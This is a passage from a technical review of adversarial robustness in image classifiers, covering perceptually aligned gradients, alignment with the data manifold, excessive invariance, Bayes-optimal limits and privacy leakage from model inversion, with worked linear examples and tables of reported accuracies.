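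The summed gradient is therefore the gradient of an arbitrary mixture of the network's final features, so its resemblance to the score is striking. Robust training may make the features clearer in general, not just the evidence for a particular class. Srinivas and colleagues saw no qualitative difference when they repeated the comparison with the gradient of the predicted class and a diffusion model that uses labels.

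LPIPS also adds some uncertainty, because its weights come from judgements about distorted photographs, and a plotted gradient is a different kind of image.

### Why the similarity falls again

If the hypothesis about appearance is right, gradients that become less clear should be turning away from the signal manifold. But a strong penalty doesn't necessarily turn them away. In the ridge regression example, raising the penalty from 0.1 to 10 made the gradient ten times shorter without changing its direction, so it would look exactly the same after the usual rescaling.

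The result changes when there are two useful directions. Suppose the manifold is a flat plane whose coordinates have variances 1 and 0.01, and the target is their sum. Each weight again shrinks to a fraction $v/(v+L)$ of its original value, where $v$ is the variance of its coordinate.

| Penalty $L$ | Weight on the first coordinate | Weight on the second | Ratio of second to first |
|---|---|---|---|
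| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The gradient turns towards the direction in which the data vary most while staying within the tangent space. In photographs, the directions of greatest variance are coarse patterns of light and dark, so an over-regularised gradient would be blurry. In the limit of a very strong penalty, the weights become proportional to the covariance between input and label. With two equally common classes, this covariance is proportional to the difference between the two average images. The gradient would then be the same blurry image for every photograph, whereas the score differs between photographs.

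If deep networks behave similarly, their gradients could lose clarity in the third regime even if they are perfectly tangent to the manifold. That would contradict the hypothesis about appearance, because tangent gradients would not always be clear.

One of at least three other possibilities is that off-manifold sensitivity may stop falling at some level, even as the penalty gets stronger. On CIFAR-10, half of the squared gradient length is off-manifold when on-manifold sensitivity is 4.8 times higher than off-manifold sensitivity. If a stronger penalty then halved the on-manifold sensitivity and left the other unchanged, the off-manifold share would rise from 0.5 to 0.8. Srinivas and colleagues found that both sensitivities fall in this regime, but they do not report the off-manifold share, so the curves alone are not enough to tell whether the gradient turns toward the manifold or away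 from it.

Incomplete training is another possible explanation for the fall in similarity. For strong gradient penalties and strong smoothness penalties, Srinivas and colleagues lowered the learning rate in proportion to the penalty but kept the number of epochs at 200, so those networks moved more slowly away from their random starting weights. Incomplete training cannot be the only cause, because the similarity also fell under the other two methods.

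The last possibility again concerns the diffusion model's score used for comparison. Randomised smoothing trains a network on noisy images, and the best possible network for that task outputs the probability of each label given the noisy image. The gradient of its log probability is a difference of density scores at the noise level used in training, and these scores describe coarser structure as that level rises. If gradients are compared with a score at one fixed noise level $\sigma$, their similarity may therefore peak where the training noise roughly matches $\sigma$, and a different $\sigma$ would move the peak. Repeating the comparison at several values of $\sigma$ would show whether the location of the peak is a property of the networks or of the diffusion model.

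### Clear gradients at small budgets

In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) found that clear gradients do not require much robustness. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 against adversaries, using four different limits on the change to each pixel value, and plotted the gradients. Even at the smallest limit, 1/255, the gradients aligned well with the image.

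| Training budget | CIFAR-10 accuracy, clean | CIFAR-10 accuracy, attack of 8/255 | MNIST accuracy after SVHN training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.88% | 0.00% | 53.98% |
| 1/255 | 90.95% | 4.53% | 75.99% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 14.41% | 75.73% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 27.30% | 77.26% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 47.37% | 69.25% |

The network trained at 1/255 was as accurate as the ordinary one and had almost no protection against a standard attack, yet its gradients already looked like the image. This fits the idea that mild robust training removes off-manifold sensitivity with little loss of accuracy. The result also means that robust accuracy is a poor guide to when gradients become clear.

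The transfer results suggest that the learned features are most useful at an intermediate level of robustness. Accuracy on unseen digits jumped at the smallest budget and dropped at the largest, and training with Gaussian noise gave a similar pattern. In a second test, from MNIST to another set of handwritten digits, accuracy rose from 75.1% without robust training to 82.4% at a moderate budget, then fell to 74.0% at the largest. Aggarwal and colleagues also used the networks to locate birds in photographs. The smallest of three budgets did best, giving the right box for 77.9% of the birds, compared with 69.9% for the largest and 60.4% for the ordinary network. These tasks measure how useful the features are, and the team judged the gradients only by eye, so the gradients need not be clearest at the budget where the features are most useful.

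### Too much invariance

The idea that a classifier can be too insensitive is older than the three regimes. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found such insensitivity in networks without robust training. They built invertible classifiers whose output consists of the class scores plus all the information the classifier does not use. By combining the class scores of one image with the unused information of another and inverting the network, they obtained images that looked like the second image but had exactly the first image's probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They produced similar images for an ordinary ResNet-152.

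By this standard even a weakly robust network is excessively invariant. But these images may be far from the original, whereas Srinivas and colleagues measure sensitivity to small changes around a photograph.

A few months later, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) argued in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that training for robustness within a fixed distance can make the problem worse. The extreme case is a classifier that gives the same answer for every image. A less extreme classifier turns every pixel of a handwritten digit black or white before classifying it, so most small changes to the pixels have no effect, but a grey 4 and a 1 can become the same image.

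Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. For each of 100 test digits, they found the most similar training digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and altered the test digit to look more like it, with a limit on how much each pixel could change. They also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results. When pixels could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, people agreed on a new label for 37% of the automatically altered images and 88% of the handmade ones.

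One of the classifiers they tested had a mathematical guarantee of at least 87% accuracy at that budget. On the automatic images it gave the original label 96% of the time, consistent with the guarantee, but agreed with the people only 63% of the time. On the handmade images it agreed with the people 12% of the time. Adversarially trained networks missed real changes of digit more often as the training budget grew. Even those trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse on these images than an undefended network. The image sets are small, but the trend held for two types of budget.

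In these experiments, excessive invariance grows from the smallest budgets upwards, with no threshold at which it begins. Srinivas and colleagues recognise their third regime by a drop in test accuracy, but excessive invariance need not cause one. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the way people collect datasets. MNIST digits are centred and cleaned, so a crude feature like the number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well and is very hard for an attacker to change. A network that relies on it scores well on the test set but is still too insensitive by human standards.

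For photographs, they show by example why the direction of a change matters more than its size. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple in one ImageNet photograph is a change of length 19. Random static of the same length is hardly visible. A classifier that treats all changes of this length alike gets one of the two cases wrong. To get both right, a classifier must be sensitive to the first change and insensitive to the second, which is close to what Srinivas and colleagues mean by relative off-manifold robustness.

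### Inputs that networks are sure about

In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues published results that seem to show no peak. For each class of CIFAR-10, they studied the set of all inputs that a network assigns to the class with a probability above 0.9. To sample from this set, they started with uniform random noise and followed the gradient of the class's log probability until the network was confident enough. They then estimated how many dimensions the samples span with the *participation ratio*,

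$$\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are the variances of the samples along their principal axes. If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 3.

For a standard network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Across 18 networks, the ratio fell as accuracy under attack rose, reaching about 250 for the most robust. The photographs of a single class have a ratio of about 10. The samples became recognisable only in the lowest-ratio classes of the most robust networks. A network with 71% accuracy under attack produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, with ratios of 140, 133 and 80. One with 43% accuracy under attack produced nothing recognisable in any class.

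The figure for the standard network is less informative than it looks. Salvatore and colleagues used up to a million samples, and a million samples of the starting noise would have a ratio of

$$\frac{3072}{1+3072/10^6}\approx 3063 .$$

So the standard network became confident after changes so small that the samples were still essentially the noise they started from. This is adversarial vulnerability, and it is consistent with their finding that the distance from a random starting point to the confident set was close to zero for standard networks.

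Among these networks, the more robust ones produced more recognisable samples, with no decline at the highest levels of robustness. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* reports a similar relationship for face images, where greater robustness generally came with more recognisable structure in the gradients used by the attack.

The 18 networks are probably not robust enough to reach a peak, so this result is compatible with one. They come from a public leaderboard that ranks networks by accuracy under attack, and a network that is excessively robust in the sense of Srinivas and colleagues would have lost too much accuracy to be listed. The method would also fail in the third regime. A classifier that gives every class of CIFAR-10 a probability of 0.1 has no inputs above 0.9, so there is no set whose dimension one could measure. Salvatore and colleagues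 had trouble reaching the threshold for 2 of the 180 combinations of network and class.

The threshold also excludes most real photographs, because robust networks usually give the correct class of a test photograph a probability of only 60% to 70%. The samples are instead exaggerated versions of a class, from a region that the test data do not reach. Srinivas and colleagues measured gradients at photographs, so the two studies describe different regions of pixel space.

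A network's behavior near the data cannot simply continue far away. Take a classifier that depends only on a tangent coordinate $a$ and ignores the off-manifold coordinate $z$. Its gradient is tangent everywhere and has an off-manifold share of zero, so it is ideal by the definitions of Srinivas and colleagues. But it confidently assigns every input with a large enough $a$ to a class, whatever the value of $z$. With thousands of off-manifold coordinates, almost all of these inputs are static, and the set they form has the highest possible dimension. Following the gradient from noise would add a bird to the static without removing any of it.

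A classifier whose confident inputs look like photographs must lose confidence as an image moves away from the manifold, so it must be sensitive to off-manifold changes at a distance from the manifold. It can still be robust to small off-manifold changes at the photographs themselves. For example, if the class score contains a term like $-z^2$, where $z$ is the distance from the manifold, the term's derivative in $z$ is zero on the manifold and grows in magnitude with distance. The fall from 3,060 to 250 dimensions suggests that robust networks acquire some of this behaviour, but off-manifold robustness at the photographs does not explain why.

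### Sparser maps that are sometimes less stable

People also want more from a gradient map than clarity. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes. They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels are equally important and close to 1 when a single pixel has all the importance. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the index from 0.49 to 0.68, as expected from the work on sparsity as an explanation. The maps also changed less when noise was added to the image.

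The robust networks did worse on a second measure of stability, *relative output stability*. It divides the relative change in the map by the change in the class scores, and takes the largest value over small perturbations that leave the prediction unchanged. Lower values are better. Adversarial training raised it from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 11.03 to 13.12 on Fashion-MNIST. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the maps of robust networks can change even if the outputs barely change.

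That may be largely due to the formula, which divides by the change in the output, and robust training is meant to reduce that change. If two networks' maps change by the same amount but one network's class scores change half as much, that network's result is twice as bad. The numerator also divides by the map's own values, pixel by pixel, so a sparse map with many values near zero can have a large relative change from tiny absolute changes. The better behaviour under input noise is easier to interpret.

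Their study with 65 graduate students gives more direct evidence of how people perceive the maps. The students rated how sufficient the maps were as explanations on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.08 for ordinary networks, 2.99 for adversarially trained ones, and 3.33 for adversarially trained ones that also contained a block that blurs early feature maps. Some students described the adversarial maps as sharper but incomplete, with missing structure around the object. Bhusal and colleagues used a single training budget for each dataset, so their study doesn't show whether a smaller one would have kept that structure. But the comments suggest that a robust gradient can omit parts of the object that people expect to see.

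### The Bayes-optimal classifier as a limit

Srinivas and colleagues recommend that robust training not make a model more robust than the Bayes-optimal classifier, and that benchmarks distinguish on-manifold from off-manifold robustness.

The idea behind the first recommendation has good support. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks of many sizes on up to 300 million CIFAR-10 images made by generative models. Their best network reached 74% accuracy under attacks that change each pixel value by up to 8/255. From the trend, they predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, however large the network and dataset become.

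They then showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that people would also reach only about 90% accuracy on the whole attacked test set. The remaining images no longer fit their original labels. One attack had altered a horse so much that people disagreed with the label "horse". A benchmark that still scores "horse" as the correct answer rewards excessive invariance.

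Turning the idea into a rule is harder, because nobody knows how robust the best classifier is. Zhang and Sun (2024) tried to calculate this in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*. Requiring a classifier to give one answer throughout a neighbourhood of each image effectively blurs the data, so the classes overlap more. This raises the smallest possible error and limits the accuracy of every robust classifier. They estimate the limit at 67.49% for CIFAR-10, where the best guaranteed accuracy at the time was 62.84%.

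The two estimates are hard to reconcile. The 67% limit is for pixel changes of up to 2/255 and should hold for any classifier, yet Bartoldson and colleagues measured 74% even for changes of up to 8/255. Their measurement may be too high, because attacks can miss some adversarial examples. But the estimate of the limit also depends on approximating the distribution of the images from a finite dataset, and Zhang and Sun acknowledge that this distribution is not known in practice. With one estimate at 67% for the smaller changes and another near 90% for the larger ones, a team could not tell at what level of robustness to stop.

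A single limit would also be wrong for most images. Tramèr and colleagues define each image's distance to the nearest image that people would label differently, and this distance varies. A 3 may be 20 pixels away from a 5, while a photograph of a ship may be much further from any image people would call a frog. With one limit for all images, a network can be excessively robust at the 3 and weakly robust at the ship. The three regimes in the plots are averages over such cases, so a network at the peak may still produce noisy gradients for some images and over-smoothed gradients for others.

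Dataset quirks are another difficulty. If bright pixels predict the digit 8 in MNIST, the Bayes-optimal classifier uses them too. A network could stay within the limit and still ignore changes that any person would notice.

The second recommendation, to report on-manifold and off-manifold sensitivity separately, does not require knowing the best possible classifier. A benchmark only needs an estimate of the tangent space at each image, which an autoencoder can provide. Two networks with the same accuracy under attack could then get different results if one had also stopped responding to changes along the manifold. The results would still depend on an uncertain estimate of the manifold's dimension.

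## Does alignment with the manifold itself make a classifier robust?

A training method could align gradients directly and skip the compute-intensive search for adversarial examples, but only if alignment causes robustness. Srinivas and colleagues argue the reverse, that robustness leads to alignment. Alignment by itself has a limited effect because it constrains only the fraction of the gradient that lies off the manifold, and a gradient fully tangent to the manifold can still be very large.

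### How much alignment can help

Let $f$ be the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival, and let $m$ be its value at some image. To a linear approximation, the shortest perturbation that changes the prediction has length $r=m/\|\nabla f\|$. An attacker who may move only within the tangent space needs a perturbation of length $r_{\text{on}}=m/\|P_x\nabla f\|$. By the definition of $F$,

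$$r=F\cdot r_{\text{on}} .$$

Raising $F$ does not by itself increase $r_{\text{on}}$. Suppose $m=1$ and the first axis is tangent to the manifold. A classifier with gradient $(100,0)$ has $F=1$ and $\rho=0$, yet a perturbation of length 0.01 changes its prediction. A classifier with gradient $(1,3)$ has $F\approx0.32$ and withstands perturbations about 30 times as long. The theorem that equates alignment with relative off-manifold robustness does not rule this out, because both of its sides are also ratios.

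The formula also limits how much alignment can help. On CIFAR-10, a gradient no better aligned than a random vector has $F\approx0.20$. If the margin $m$ and the tangent part stay the same, perfect alignment makes the shortest attack only five times as long. The rise in $F$ from 0.31 to 0.68 that Bordt and colleagues measured on MNIST32 would account for a factor of 2.2 in attack length.

### Training gradients towards chosen pictures

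Ganz and colleagues trained classifiers for perceptually aligned gradients without showing them any perturbed images. They minimised

$$\ell(f(x),y)+\lambda\sum_{c=1}^{C}\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_xf_c(x),\,g_c(x)\big)\Big),$$

where $f_c$ is the score of class $c$ and $g_c(x)$ is a target picture for its gradient at $x$. The cosine depends only on direction, so the objective puts no price on the gradient's length.

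Nobody has true target gradients, so the team tried four substitutes. Three of them point from the image towards a representative of the class, $g_c(x)=r_c-x$. The representative is one arbitrary training image, the average of the class, or the image's nearest neighbour in a sample of the class. The fourth comes from a diffusion model and uses Bayes' rule at a moderate noise level:

$$g_c=\nabla\log p(x_t\mid c)-\nabla\log p(x_t)=\nabla\log p(c\mid x_t),$$

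where $x_t$ is a noisy version of the image.

The first experiment used a toy dataset in which all points lie on a straight line in the plane, in six clusters that alternate between two classes. A small network trained in the ordinary way and one trained with nearest-neighbour targets both classified every test point correctly. Under attacks of length up to 15, accuracy fell to 0.0% for the ordinary network and 75.5% for the other.

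In this dataset the targets are exactly tangent, because the nearest neighbour always lies on the same line. The classes are also far apart, since neighbouring cluster centres are separated by about 45, which puts a boundary halfway between them about 22 from each. A classifier that used only the position along the line, with boundaries at these halfway points, would resist about 99.9% of these attacks. The experiment therefore shows that alignment can make a classifier much more robust when $r_{\text{on}}$ is already large, though the trained network fell well short of this ideal.

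For photographs, the team measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that need no tuning. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean images | Attack of total length 0.5 | Attack of 8/255 per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Target: one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Target: class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
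| Target: nearest neighbour | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Target: diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, total length | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, per pixel value | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

The diffusion targets came close to adversarial training against attacks that limit the total length of the perturbation, but they lost 15 percentage points of clean accuracy. Against attacks that limit the change to each pixel, they did much worse than training on that same type of attack. Ganz and colleagues suspect this is because cosine similarity is a Euclidean measure.

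Diffusion targets did better than adversarial training in two other settings. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, they gave 65.96% accuracy under the length-limited attack, against 46.04% for adversarial training, which is known to need a lot of data. With a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, they gave 61.02%, against 42.99% for adversarial training, and the transformer's clean accuracy rose from 80.51% to 85.75%. But the three simpler targets gave the transformer only about 14% to 15% under attack, so their effect depends heavily on the network.

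### What the targets contain

These results show that a network can become fairly robust without training on adversarial examples. They are weaker evidence that alignment with the manifold causes this robustness.

The simple targets are not tangent to the manifold of photographs. Moving a picture of a frog slightly towards a picture of a ship produces a faint double exposure, and Ganz and colleagues note a ghosting effect in these targets. Training with targets built from one arbitrary image per class still gave 46.63% accuracy under attack.

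The robustness could also come from the smoothness of the targets. For a fixed representative, $r_c-x$ is the gradient of $-\tfrac12\|x-r_c\|^2$. A network that matched these targets in both length and direction would assign each image to the class with the nearest representative. The gradient of the difference between two class scores would then be $r_a-r_b$, which is the same for every $x$. Such a classifier is crude but hard to attack, because its boundaries are flat and lie halfway between distant representatives. The cosine objective pushes the network only part of the way towards this classifier, because it constrains the direction of the gradients but not their length. A useful control would be to replace each representative with a fixed pattern of static. If the network were still robust, the robustness would not come from what the representatives depict.

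A different problem with the diffusion targets is that copying them is close to copying a robust teacher. The targets, $\nabla\log p(c\mid x_t)$, are gradients of the best possible classifier for noisy images, which is what randomised smoothing is meant to learn. Ganz and colleagues rule out robust teachers in their own study because the student would get its robustness from the teacher's adversarial training. Their diffusion model was not trained on adversarial examples, but it was trained on noisy images. It also supplies far more information than a label does, with ten gradients of 3,072 values for every training image.

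Ganz and colleagues found that a larger weight $\lambda$ gave both clearer gradients and more robustness. Adding their objective to adversarial training also helped. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, it raised accuracy under the per-pixel attack from 43.54% to 45.78%. But they judged clarity by eye, from the images that appear after many steps along the gradient, and their objective does not hold the gradient's length or the margin constant, so a higher $\lambda$ may change those too. The edge-alignment objective of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also ignores length, so it too leaves open whether alignment itself produces the robustness.

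### Rewarding the tangent fraction alone

Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, isolated tangent alignment more cleanly. They projected the MNIST digits onto 28 principal components, so that every image lies exactly in a known flat subspace, and added a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\ell(f(x),y)+\alpha\,\frac{\|\nabla f\|}{\|P\nabla f\|}.$$

The fraction is $1/F$, which reaches its minimum of 1 when the gradient lies entirely in the subspace. Unlike the targets in the previous experiments, the penalty does not favour any direction within the subspace.

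Bell and colleagues trained four fully connected networks: an ordinary one, one with the penalty, one with adversarial training using perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel value, and one with both. The penalty and adversarial training each made the gradient clearly more tangent to the manifold than ordinary training did, and the penalty did so slightly more. But the penalty raised accuracy under attack only slightly, while adversarial training raised it much more. They declined to call the penalised network robust against multi-step attacks. Combining the two methods gave the best results against a single-step attack, but not against a multi-step one.

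Two networks with similar alignment differed widely in robustness. The projection removes the usual doubt about the estimated manifold, so the adversarially trained network must owe its advantage to something other than $F$ at the images. One candidate is $r_{\text{on}}$, since an attacker who gains nothing from off-manifold directions can still move within the subspace. Melamed and colleagues saw a similar split when they used smaller starting weights.

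Another possible explanation is how the gradient behaves a short distance from the images. The penalty applies only at the images themselves, while adversarial training also shapes the network around them. Bell and colleagues lean towards an explanation of this kind, in which a linear approximation of the manifold is enough to resist a single linear step but not an attack that follows the gradient as it changes direction.

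The experiment is small, with networks of only two hidden layers. The digits had lost detail in the projection, and an ordinary network reached only 92% accuracy on them. Still, it is the closest test of the claim that tangent alignment is sufficient for robustness, and the results count against that claim. Ganz and colleagues may have obtained larger gains because their targets specify where each class lies as well as which subspace to stay in.

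### Attacks that stay on the manifold

Stutz and colleagues argue that ordinary generalisation determines $r_{\text{on}}$, which may limit robustness. They define an on-manifold adversarial example as an image on the manifold that the classifier gets wrong, although the original label is still the most probable one under the true data distribution. By this definition, it is an ordinary test error found by deliberate search.

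In networks trained on between 250 and 40,000 images, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often as test error fell. The relationship was close for computer-generated letters and handwritten characters, but looser for clothing, where the autoencoders approximated the manifold less well. Without adversarial training, the success of ordinary attacks barely depended on the amount of training data.

The formula $r=F\cdot r_{\text{on}}$ predicts that ordinary robustness should improve with $r_{\text{on}}$ if $F$ stays the same. Either $F$ fell as the networks improved, or the linear approximation is too crude for attacks that change each pixel by up to 0.3 of its range. Such strong attacks may also succeed so often that small improvements are hard to detect, although Stutz and colleagues reached the same conclusion on face images using the average size of the perturbation.

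Training on the on-manifold adversarial examples improved test accuracy, most of all when training images were scarce. Adversarial training in pixel space, however, needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of normal training. The proposed explanation is that pixel-space attacks leave the manifold, so the network has to learn to handle noise patterns in addition to its actual task.

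*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) found that training against on-manifold attacks gives little protection against ordinary ones, and vice versa. Its on-manifold attack changes the internal code of an image generator. The accuracies below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean images | Pixel-space attack | On-manifold attack |
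|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| Adversarial, pixel space | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| Adversarial, on-manifold | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |
| Both | 79.21% | 49.77% | 28.54% |

On ImageNet, the network trained adversarially in pixel space kept 38.88% accuracy under the pixel-space attack and 7.23% under the on-manifold attack. On-manifold training raised clean accuracy on ImageNet from 74.72% to 78.10%, as Stutz and colleagues would expect, but lowered it on CIFAR-10 by about 13 points.

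The two attack columns use different scales. A small change to a generator's latent code can change many pixels a lot. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting images are not close to the originals, and some may no longer match their labels. To compare attacks of equal size, they restricted perturbations to the directions in which a class varies most or least. An ordinary network kept 12% accuracy under attacks in the 500 directions of greatest variation and 22% in the 500 directions of least variation.

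The corresponding figures for an adversarially trained network are hard to trust. Accuracy was 58.74% and 66.43% under attacks restricted to 1,000 directions, and the lower figure is reported for the directions of least variation, which contradicts the paper's conclusion. Both figures are below the 73.22% reported for an unrestricted attack, but a restricted attack cannot be stronger than an unrestricted one of the same length unless the search for the unrestricted attack was poor.

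### Why adversarial training neglects the manifold

Xiao and colleagues explain the neglect with a model in which two classes are Gaussian clouds with means $\pm\mu$ and the same covariance. The classifier learns a mean and a variance $\lambda_i$ for each principal direction, and its weight on that direction is $\mu_i/\lambda_i$. They solved a slightly modified version of the adversarial training problem exactly. The solution keeps the mean but inflates every variance by the factor

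$$\frac12+\frac{1}{L\lambda_i}+\sqrt{\frac14+\frac{1}{L\lambda_i}},$$

where a larger $L$ corresponds to a weaker attack. With $L=100$, the factor is 1.02 for a direction of variance 1, about 2.6 for variance 0.01 and about 110 for variance 0.0001. The classifier's weights shrink by the same factors. Adversarial training therefore almost removes the classifier's reliance on directions in which the data hardly vary and leaves the others nearly untouched, much as the ridge penalty did in the earlier linear example.

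This agrees with the off-manifold robustness hypothesis and with the CIFAR-10 measurements by Srinivas and colleagues, in which moderate regularisation left on-manifold sensitivity intact. Xiao and colleagues observed that, as a consequence, attacks along the manifold keep working. A network in the Bayes-aligned regime can thus have gradients tangent to the manifold and high accuracy but little resistance to on-manifold attacks.

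Stronger regularisation does not fix this. It makes the network insensitive along the manifold, but on-manifold robustness in the sense of Stutz and colleagues requires correct classification there, and a network that does not distinguish a 3 from an 8 makes errors. More data and on-manifold training both address these errors directly.

### Aligned gradients and private training data

Alignment may also weaken privacy. Peng and colleagues proposed that attackers can more easily reconstruct faces from a recognition network's training data when the gradient of the loss lies closer to the tangent space of the manifold formed by an image generator's outputs. They measure this alignment with $F$.

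They tested this on the face-recognition networks they had trained further to raise $F$. They measured leakage as the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier recognised as the targeted person.

| Alignment score in training | Test accuracy | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.175 (ordinary network) | 96.53% | 77.92% |
| 0.253 | 94.92% | 79.68% |
| 0.339 | 93.75% | 80.76% |
| 0.406 | 91.80% | 69.72% |

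Leakage rose by about three points as the score nearly doubled, and then leakage fell sharply. The rise is more informative than its size suggests, because earlier work found that less accurate networks usually leak less. Peng and colleagues attribute the later fall to poorer generalisation. Neither change is very certain, because there was only one network for each score.

Their training method has a flaw that makes the result harder to interpret. To save computation, it rewards alignment of the sum of all class gradients, assuming that the sum is never more aligned than the individual gradients are on average. This assumption is false in general. For example, the gradients $(1,10)$ and $(1,-10)$ each have $F\approx0.1$ when the first axis is tangent, but their sum, $(2,0)$, has $F=1$. Training can therefore meet the objective with gradients whose off-manifold components cancel. The method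 did produce some real alignment, since the loss gradients of the network with a score of 0.339 were also more tangent during reconstruction.

Robustness itself appears to matter more than the alignment score for how much a network leaks about its training data. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) presents causal evidence, from networks deliberately trained to use non-robust features, that relying on these features reduces leakage. Non-robust features are patterns that predict the label but are imperceptible and easily disturbed. In measurements from *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, one of these networks classified 94.1% of test faces correctly and had 5.8% leakage, while an undefended network classified 94.3% correctly and had 82.3% leakage.

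The study behind these measurements also tested whether this trade-off holds beyond the few defences in the earlier work. It predicted leakage from a network's accuracy on clean and attacked images, fitting the relationship to 16 networks and testing it on 32 others that used different defences or training methods. With stronger attacks than usual, the prediction had a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.740 (1 is a perfect fit) on the new networks. The alignment score of Peng and colleagues had a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.244 on the fitted networks and 0.085 on the new ones.

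The poor result for alignment does not count directly against Srinivas and colleagues. As the study points out, its score measures alignment with the manifold of the attacker's generator, not the signal manifold. The score also depends on the generator, the loss and the current state of the reconstruction, whereas accuracy under attack depends only on the network.

The strength of the trade-off depends on which classifier is used to identify the reconstructed faces. An ordinary classifier recognised the right person in 43.0% of reconstructions from a strongly adversarially trained network and 82.3% of those from the undefended network. For an adversarially trained classifier, the rates were 90.1% and 46.3%, so which network appears to leak more depends on the classifier. The figure of 0.740 comes from the adversarially trained classifier; with the ordinary one it was 0.655. An adversarially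 trained classifier may simply be best at recognising what another robust network has learned, and only a test with human viewers could show whether its results reflect what a person would see.
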